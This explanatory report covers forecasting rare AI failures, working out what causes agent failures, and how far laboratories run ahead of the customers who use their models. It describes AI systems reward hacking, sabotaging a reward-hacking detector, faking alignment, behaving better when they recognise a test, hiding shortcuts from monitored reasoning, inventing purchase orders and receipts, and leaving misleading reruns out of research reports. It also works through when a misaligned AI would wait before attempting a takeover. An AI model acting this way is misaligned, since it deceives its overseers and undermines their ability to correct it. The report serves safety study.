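Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another AI model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers made forecasts for several Claude models from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, then compared the forecasts with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

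The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, while the method based on the highest values still did so 34 per cent of the time.

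In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A developer can compute this in a single step. Because a real user could get the same information in many different wordings, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses to each request and checking them for a revealing keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would work more than half the time. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute even for short answers, and would take far more for an agent that needs fifty steps per attempt.

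Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour closer to misalignment. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a wide variety of system prompts, such as one for a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice on a written question may not match its behaviour in a more open-ended situation.

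The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue to billions of requests, but they did not test the millionfold jump from a thousand to a billion. Their test requests also came from the same source as the later ones. In real use, attackers change their approach when it fails, and customers use a model for new jobs that nobody thought to include in the test.

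This method forecasts how often a behaviour will occur, but not how much harm it will do. To estimate the harm, a company would have to combine the forecast with the barriers in the precursor calculation. If an agent were forecast to try to delete the database 12 times a year once it was in wider use, the company could estimate the yearly risk before the first attempt. But if the forecast of 12 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the resulting estimate of 0.012 catastrophes a year could be anything from 0.0012 to 0.12.

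### When extrapolation is justified

Each of these methods needs a known path from the small event to the large one. A manager can check for one by asking what else would have had to go wrong. For a rockfall in an empty tunnel, a miner would have had to be there. For the £480 refund to lead to serious trouble for the retailer, the clerk would have had to miss it, and the same thing would have had to happen thousands of times. Wrong refunds are therefore a reasonable basis for estimating financial losses, but not for estimating the chance that an AI system will sabotage a laboratory's research, because nobody can describe how a wrong refund would lead to sabotage.

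Conditions must also stay much the same between the counting period and the forecast period. Nuclear plants keep the same basic design for decades, and even their risk estimates are hard to compare across periods. An AI agent's model or permissions may change within months, which makes old failure counts and the constants *A* and *k* out of date.

The last requirement is that the system does not change its behaviour when the stakes rise. Engineers can usually assume this, since a valve is no more likely to stick because the backup valve is broken. But an AI agent might be able to find out which safeguards are working before it acts. In the database example, the 5 per cent figure applies only if the agent's attempts don't depend on whether the permission check is working. An agent that waited until the check was down would get past it every time, and until then the company would have no attempts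 to count.

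## Judging whether an AI failure shares a cause with a catastrophic one

To judge whether a small failure is a warning of a much larger one, an investigator has to find out why it happened. An agent may refund £480 because it misread a number, or because it learned in training that generous refunds end conversations quickly. The next model will probably misread fewer numbers, but it may bring the habit of buying off customers into work where much more is at stake.

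### Four questions about a failure

An investigator can sort most failures by asking four questions in order. Each question has a test, which the investigator should run dozens of times on a copy of the system that contains made-up records.

1. Could the system have done the task correctly? Give it the same task with clean inputs and plain instructions. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill.
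2. Did the error improve its score? The score may come from training, such as passing a program's automatic tests, or from a target in the company's instructions. Honest mistakes fall on both sides of a target. Reward hacking produces errors that help to meet it, and if the company's own target is the cause, they become rarer when the investigator removes it.
3. Did the system misreport what it did? Compare its account with logs it cannot alter. Then repeat the task with and without a notice that someone will check the result. Behaviour that improves only under observation suggests concealment.
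4. Does the failure disappear when one agent does the whole job? If so, the cause lies in how the team divides the work.

A failure can have more than one cause, since an agent may cheat to meet a target and then hide the cheating. Once the investigator has identified a likely cause, they can test how widely it applies by giving the system a different job with the same incentive. An agent that invents delivery records to meet one target may invent inspection records to meet another.

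| Cause | What a low-stakes case reveals | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | How often the system gets this kind of task wrong | Usually |
| Reward hacking | That something other than the intended job earns the reward | Not reliably, since it may find better shortcuts |
| Concealment | That the system will mislead the people supervising it | It may only hide things better |
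| Division of work among agents | That no agent takes responsibility for the whole result | Experiments show no clear trend |

An unskilled agent can still do enormous damage if a company gives it access to everything. But people know how to deal with a lack of skill, and a company can measure its progress. Reward hacking deserves more attention even when the harm is trivial, and it played a part in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. A single confirmed case of concealment is strong evidence of a problem, but a long record without one may mean only that nobody has caught the system.

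Incompetence and deceit are often hard to tell apart. A coding agent that says it has saved files when it hasn't may be lying, or may not know that the save failed. An investigator could give the agent a tool that lists saved files and repeat the task. A confused agent should correct itself when it sees an empty list. If the agent reads the list and still reports success, confusion is a much weaker explanation.

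### The treacherous turn

The most serious objection to learning from small failures is that the most dangerous systems might not produce any. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

Bostrom imagines AI spreading gradually through transport, industry and the armed forces. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, so engineers build systems with better judgement, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people conclude from good data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better as its intelligence increases. When they let it out, it turns against them.

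Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it pursues its own aims. The people in the story study the evidence carefully, but they judge the system's aims by the falling accident rate, even though every accident they studied came from a lack of skill.

Two of Bostrom's variations are even harder to detect. In one, an AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar aims. It deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. In the other, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it has no plan to deceive anyone. For years, it does this best by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough to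 find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Investigators could have read all its early reasoning and found nothing sinister, because it had not yet thought of the harmful method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. It says those methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

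*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that harm need not grow in proportion to capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster clear enough to alarm people would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people could easily misread it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a weapon, developers might draw the same lesson as in Bostrom's story and conclude that they needed a smarter AI that could not be tricked.

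A short calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has dangerous hidden aims. Let *q* be the probability that a model with such aims would give itself away during several years of low-stakes work, and assume that a safe model never raises a false alarm. After a clean record, the probability of hidden aims is:

0.1 × (1 − *q*) / [0.1 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9]

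If *q* is 90 per cent, the laboratory's estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If *q* is 50 per cent, it falls to about 5 per cent. If *q* is zero, it stays at 10 per cent no matter how long the record is. Bostrom's argument implies that *q* is close to zero for the systems that matter most.

### Would a deceptive system wait?

In a 2020 online debate among several researchers on this question, Evan Hubinger argued that the first very capable AI systems would probably be very similar. Because such a system is expensive to train but cheap to copy, most organisations would use an existing one or imitate the method that produced it. If the original system were deceptive and its developer missed this during training, the others would probably be deceptive too. They could wait and act together at the best moment, without any earlier, isolated failure to alert anyone.

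Rohin Shah replied that this required a sudden jump in ability, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate a successful takeover. Without a jump, people would catch some deceptive systems that were too incompetent to succeed. Others might expect to be replaced and try a plan they knew was unlikely to work. Shah also thought that companies would train their systems further for different jobs, which would make the systems' aims less uniform.

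Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, disagreed that a jump was necessary. He distinguished an AI's ability to take over from its ability to deceive and its ability to judge whether a takeover would work. All three could improve gradually, but if the AI became good at deception and judgement first, it would not attempt a takeover until it was likely to succeed. He compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

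Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning. Hubinger wanted a deployed system to cause obvious harm while trying to avoid detection, while Shah was willing to include discoveries in a laboratory. Shah then gave probabilities for warnings of increasing severity, assuming no sudden jump and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do that much damage:

| Warning | Shah's estimate |
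|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly to reputation | 95% |
| Something comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling a company's money | 90% |
| Major damage and worldwide news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Kokotajlo's guesses from 2020 are one person's view, but they show that someone can expect many small warnings and still doubt that the clearest one will come. He thought there would probably be minor warnings and expected them to make people only moderately more careful.

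Hubinger's point about similarity affects whether a misaligned system would do better to act now or wait. Suppose the system has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now, and a successor with the same aims would have an 80 per cent chance in two years. The developer will replace the model four times in between. If *r* is the chance that each replacement keeps the same aims, waiting succeeds with probability 0.8 × *r*⁴. The two choices are equally likely to succeed when *r* is 50 per cent. When *r* is 90 per cent, waiting has about a 52 per cent chance of success, so a calculating system would wait. When *r* is 40 per cent, waiting has only about a 2 per cent chance, so the system would do better to act at once, and it would very probably fail where people could see it.

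The calculation assumes a system with stable aims and a good sense of its own chances. A less coherent system might act early without good reason, which would be better for everyone else. But Paul Christiano, in another discussion with Kokotajlo that year, thought people would probably eliminate other failures gradually until only the patient, treacherous ones remained. Because of this selection effect, a company that fixes every visible fault should expect the remaining faults to be less visible on average.

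AI systems already hide small things clumsily. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an ordinary agent built from an official Google tutorial, with no attacker involved. When one of its tools returned something unexpected, the agent identified the rule that applied and a safe way to refuse. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and considered in its written reasoning what an evaluator would be able to see. This is the kind of early, incompetent concealment that Shah expected. It is only one case, and people could recognise the concealment because the agent wrote down its reasons.

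### Experiments on how small faults spread

If small and large failures result from the same training, a small failure could be a useful warning even when the system has no long-term plan. The strongest evidence for this is Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*.

Anthropic's researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with a success code before any test has run. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, on tasks from Anthropic's actual training that they knew were open to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

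At about the same point in training, the model became more misaligned on every measure, although nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear better aligned than it was. The fake test results had the same cause as the sabotage, but a programmer who noticed only the fake results would have seen a minor nuisance.

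The researchers also found that the shortcut was only part of the cause. In another version of the training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that a model learns something general about defying instructions only when its cheating goes against them.

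The experiment showed that the fault can spread, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable tasks. The model was also poor at hiding its intentions, which supports the view that misaligned systems may reveal themselves early.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested more directly whether low-stakes cheating leads to high-stakes cheating. The experimenters trained models on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, then gave them tasks where cheating would do serious harm. Successful cheating on the serious tasks rose from 28 to 78 per cent. In a related experiment, training only on tasks with no oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23 to 50 per cent. The harmful generalisation was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller, less capable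 GPT-4.1-mini.

All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned to recognise a format. An office agent that cheats on a sales target will not necessarily cheat when lives are at stake. Still, the results are a good reason to test an agent with the same temptation in a second job before deciding that its fault is trivial.

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on examples of good responses, may be another place to look for a common cause. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* links it to the safety-related behaviour of Google's Gemini models. The behaviours examined included wrong choices in ethical dilemmas, recognising tests, refusing harmless requests and reward hacking. A shared training stage is weaker evidence of a common cause than a shared fault, because different examples could cause different behaviours.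 Developers can investigate this by changing the examples and seeing which behaviours change together, but customers usually cannot.

That kind of experiment partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that AI laboratories cannot trace a failure to its cause, and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to identify damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line as a probable cause, and they knew how the pure oxygen and the blocked vent controls had made the fire worse. Anthropic's researchers did find which part of the training produced the sabotage, but they had built the fault themselves, which made it much easier to find than one that appears unexpectedly in a customer's office.

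### Models that recognise tests

A system could make a treacherous turn only if it could tell when misbehaviour was safe. Recognising a test is an early form of that ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. Given one example from an evaluation and one from real use, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. The models tested are now well over a year old.

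Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against covert action before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, in which case the rate in real work would be higher than 0.4 per cent.

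The effect can also make behaviour worse. According to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a short news summary of more recent research, Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it took a scenario for a game or a simulation without consequences. Tests can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance. In the calculation about hidden aims, false alarms would make a detected failure weaker evidence of danger.

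Cautious adoption has an advantage over laboratory tests because a customer's refund request is real and should look real to the model. This advantage is limited, because a model that can tell a test from real work may also be able to tell a refund clerk's permissions from a system administrator's. Good behaviour with a clerk's permissions would then be poor evidence of how the model would behave with an administrator's.

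### Repairs that remove only the symptom

Penalising a bad behaviour may teach a model either to stop it or to hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

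Anyone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. For a rough estimate of how the number of shortcuts changed, suppose there were 1,000 at the start and that they increased by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | about 801 |
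| Not mentioned | 112 | about 459 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. Mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, much less than the suspicious words did, perhaps because the model discussed them more briefly or in different terms. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

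Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem when they tried to repair their cheating model with ordinary safety training, which is based on people's preferences about chat responses. The model then behaved well in conversations resembling that training but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A company that tested the repaired model by chatting with it would have passed it. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

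Training can make what a model shows differ from what it does even if the model has no long-term plan, as in both of these results. A company can cause the same gap by accident. If the retailer tells its agent never to mention refunds above the price paid, the logs may look better while the agent keeps making those refunds. To check a repair, an investigator should measure the harmful outcome itself, using records the agent does not write, and include at least one task that the people who made the repair never saw.

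### Failures that need a team

Some failures occur only when agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents received 400 artificial patient records and had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

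The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed for the safety goal would bring the average to $1,445, which is above the cost goal. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

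Teams built from Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview teams lost the least, at 3 points, while teams built from the other models lost between 12 and 17. A company could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its record on the other task.

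Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to fix it when they did. Across all the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to about 4 points, so those behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of it. The explanation was much weaker for the news task.

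Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts which agents had tested or ignored a problem, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

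The main difficulty for a cautious company is that a clean trial with one agent does not test for this fault. If the retailer replaces its refund agent with three agents, one that reads emails, one that checks orders and one that pays refunds, it has a new system and should start its record again. A low-stakes failure in a team of agents is valuable evidence about larger teams that divide the work the same way, and it can happen even if none of the agents has a hidden aim.

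### Sorting an office failure

Suppose a property-management company uses two agents in its accounts office. One matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, and the other reviews the result. They are instructed to aim for no unmatched invoices by the end of the month. In March the agents report that all 412 invoices match. An accountant then notices that nine of the purchase orders are dated after the work was done. The first agent had created them. All nine invoices were genuine, so the company has lost nothing, and the office manager wants to block the agent from creating purchase orders and move on.

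The accountant saves the logs and repeats the task on a copy of the system. When she gives the first agent only the nine invoices and asks whether an order exists for each, it correctly answers no every time, so it has the skill to do the job.

She then runs the full task 50 times with the original instructions, and the agent creates false orders in 30 runs. When she replaces the target with an instruction to list any unmatched invoices, the agent creates false orders in one run. The target is therefore a large part of the cause, which points to reward hacking.

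The agent's March report described the orders as existing ones, although the log shows the agent creating them minutes earlier. To test for concealment, the accountant restores the target and adds a note that an auditor will examine all new orders. The agent creates false orders in four of 50 runs. That could mean it hides misconduct when it expects nobody to look, or that the note made the rule clearer. She then tries a version that states the rule against creating orders but doesn't mention an auditor. The agent creates them in 26 runs, so the prospect of inspection makes much more difference than the rule does.

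The reviewing agent had noticed the late dates and written that they were outside its task. When the accountant has one agent do the whole job, false orders still appear in 28 runs. Dividing the work therefore did not cause the false orders, but it did allow them to pass review. Making the reviewer responsible for the final accounts would help catch them.

Finally, the accountant gives the first agent a different job with a similar target, preparing expense claims with no missing receipts. The agent invents receipts in 11 of 50 runs. The manager's fix would have stopped the false purchase orders but not the invented receipts.

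The company has evidence that the model will falsify a record to meet a target and misdescribe what it did, and that it does so less when it expects a check. The same fault could matter a great deal in a laboratory that asks the model to make a safety test pass. Neither this evidence nor 50 clean runs after a repair would establish whether the model has a lasting aim of its own. The accountant can remove the target, keep the agent away from the order system and send her results to the developer, the only party able to find out what in the model's training produced the behaviour.

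## Comparing the pace of learning with the pace of laboratory development

The accountant who caught the false purchase orders can send her results to the agent's developer. By the time they arrive, the developer may have spent months using a much more capable model for its own work. How much her results help depends on how quickly companies learn from AI compared with how quickly laboratories improve it.

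### Two timetables

A laboratory can use a new model as soon as it works. Its engineers already have the computers and the expertise, and they don't need to buy anything. A customer has to wait for the release, review the product, buy it, try it on a few tasks and only then widen its use. Here is an invented timetable for the retailer, starting on the day the laboratory first uses the model:

| Stage | Months |
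|---|---|
| The laboratory uses the model before releasing it | 2 |
| The retailer reviews and buys it | 3 |
| The retailer connects it to the order system and trains the clerks | 2 |
| The agent handles 3,000 refund requests | 3.5 |
| The retailer investigates a failure and reports it | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12** |

The retailer's report therefore describes a model that the laboratory first used a year earlier. A simple formula shows how much difference that makes. Suppose the length of task that AI models can do doubles every *d* months, and a company's experience lags *L* months behind the laboratory. The laboratory's current model can then do tasks longer than those of the model the company knows by a factor of:

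2^(*L*/*d*)

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a one-year lag amounts to three doublings, or a factor of 8. With a doubling time of two months, the same lag amounts to six doublings, or a factor of 64.

### The current doubling time

The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and records their times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an even chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours.

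This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026) and has grown faster since. METR's newest measurements of public models are in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Press coverage of the update, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

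| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 102 | 4,096 |

At the current pace, a company that is a year behind has experience with models that could do about half a day's work, while the laboratory has one that can do a week's work. Even a company that learns as fast as it used to has fallen further behind, because a twelve-month lag used to mean that the laboratory's model could do tasks 3.3 times as long. To return to that ratio, the company would have to cut its lag to about six months.

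Few published studies measure the lag. Adoption surveys count the companies that use AI but provide little information on how old their models are or how long approval took. Two cases discussed earlier suggest a range. PocketOS lost its database on 24 April 2026 to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, so a small software company can be less than three months behind a release. By contrast, the most detailed study of agents in regular business use, by Pan and colleagues, has data only up to November 2025. A regulator who relies on it in December 2026 is using evidence at least a year old, and some of the teams in it were deliberately keeping older models. Individual companies may learn within a few months, but the shared evidence that regulators need takes much longer.

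### How far to trust the factor

The doubling time is the most robust part of the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. With a year's lag, a change of that size would put the factor between 8 and 13. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

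Equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the problem matters less for today's models than for those of a few years ago.

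A bigger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agents it tests do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own employees' use of AI. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compares the same models, the extrapolated horizons are still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

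Some of this difference may arise because employees give AI impossible or badly described tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If the horizon grows more slowly in real work than in tests, *d* is longer and the retailer has more time than the table suggests.

The factor also measures only one kind of capability, and a lesson doesn't become ten times less useful when the horizon grows tenfold. Railway's customers need a confirmation step before deletions whichever model they use, but a finding that Opus 4.6 tends to guess when its credentials fail may not apply to its successor.

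### How far ahead the laboratories are

The first two months in the retailer's timetable are the gap between a model's internal use and its public release, and for some models that gap has been longer. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July post from the AI Futures Project. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the Mythos Preview model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They describe weeks or months of internal use before a possible release as normal practice at frontier developers.

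AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months.

A long wait does not always mean a large lead in capability. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, examines a chart of Anthropic's models in which two internal models had the same dates as public ones. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on an index that was rising by 29 points a year, a lead of about three weeks. This is an informal reading of two pairs of models, and the internal versions may have been closely related to the public ones.

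At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lead of three weeks is a factor of 1.1 and a lead of four months is a factor of 2.2. If a customer then takes another eight months to learn anything, that adds a factor of 4.7, which multiplied by 2.2 gives the tenfold difference in the table. In this example, the customer's own delay contributes more than the laboratory's secrecy, and it is the only part the customer can shorten.

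The gap also distorts outsiders' view of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

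The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

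Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

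METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

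Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety work. That check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. For example, if methods used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total.

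Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computers to run experiments. On the simple assumption that both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

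If the estimate of a tenfold speedup is right, the laboratory's researchers can do 150 weeks' worth of thinking and coding during the 15 weeks in which the retailer's agent handles its 3,000 requests. Overall progress only doubles because their experiments still take time. AI does not make the retailer's customers return their kettles any faster, so the agent still needs 15 weeks to receive and handle those requests.

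The trend behind the 3.6-month doubling time includes recent models, so it already reflects some of the acceleration. Halving the doubling time because of METR's finding would therefore be a mistake. If task length did start to double every 1.8 months, a year's lag would mean a difference in task length of about 100 times.

Even Anthropic may have recognised the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A customer or regulator, with much less data, could hardly have noticed sooner.

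### What AI still does badly in research

Speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can make a discovery by itself. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

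Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method slowed training, and after adjusting for that, Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models that already knew about the human method failed to match it, so implementing an idea was difficult, as was coming up with one.

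Both original models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. This closely resembles what the accounts agent did when it created purchase orders to meet its target, but here the false result could influence how a laboratory builds its next model.

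METR's evidence is consistent with Epoch AI's. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

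Laboratories therefore still depend on human judgement, which slows them down and gives everyone else some time. It is hard to estimate how much, because Epoch AI tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Part of the delay comes from people checking the models' exaggerated results, and a laboratory in a hurry could check less.

### If the danger comes before release

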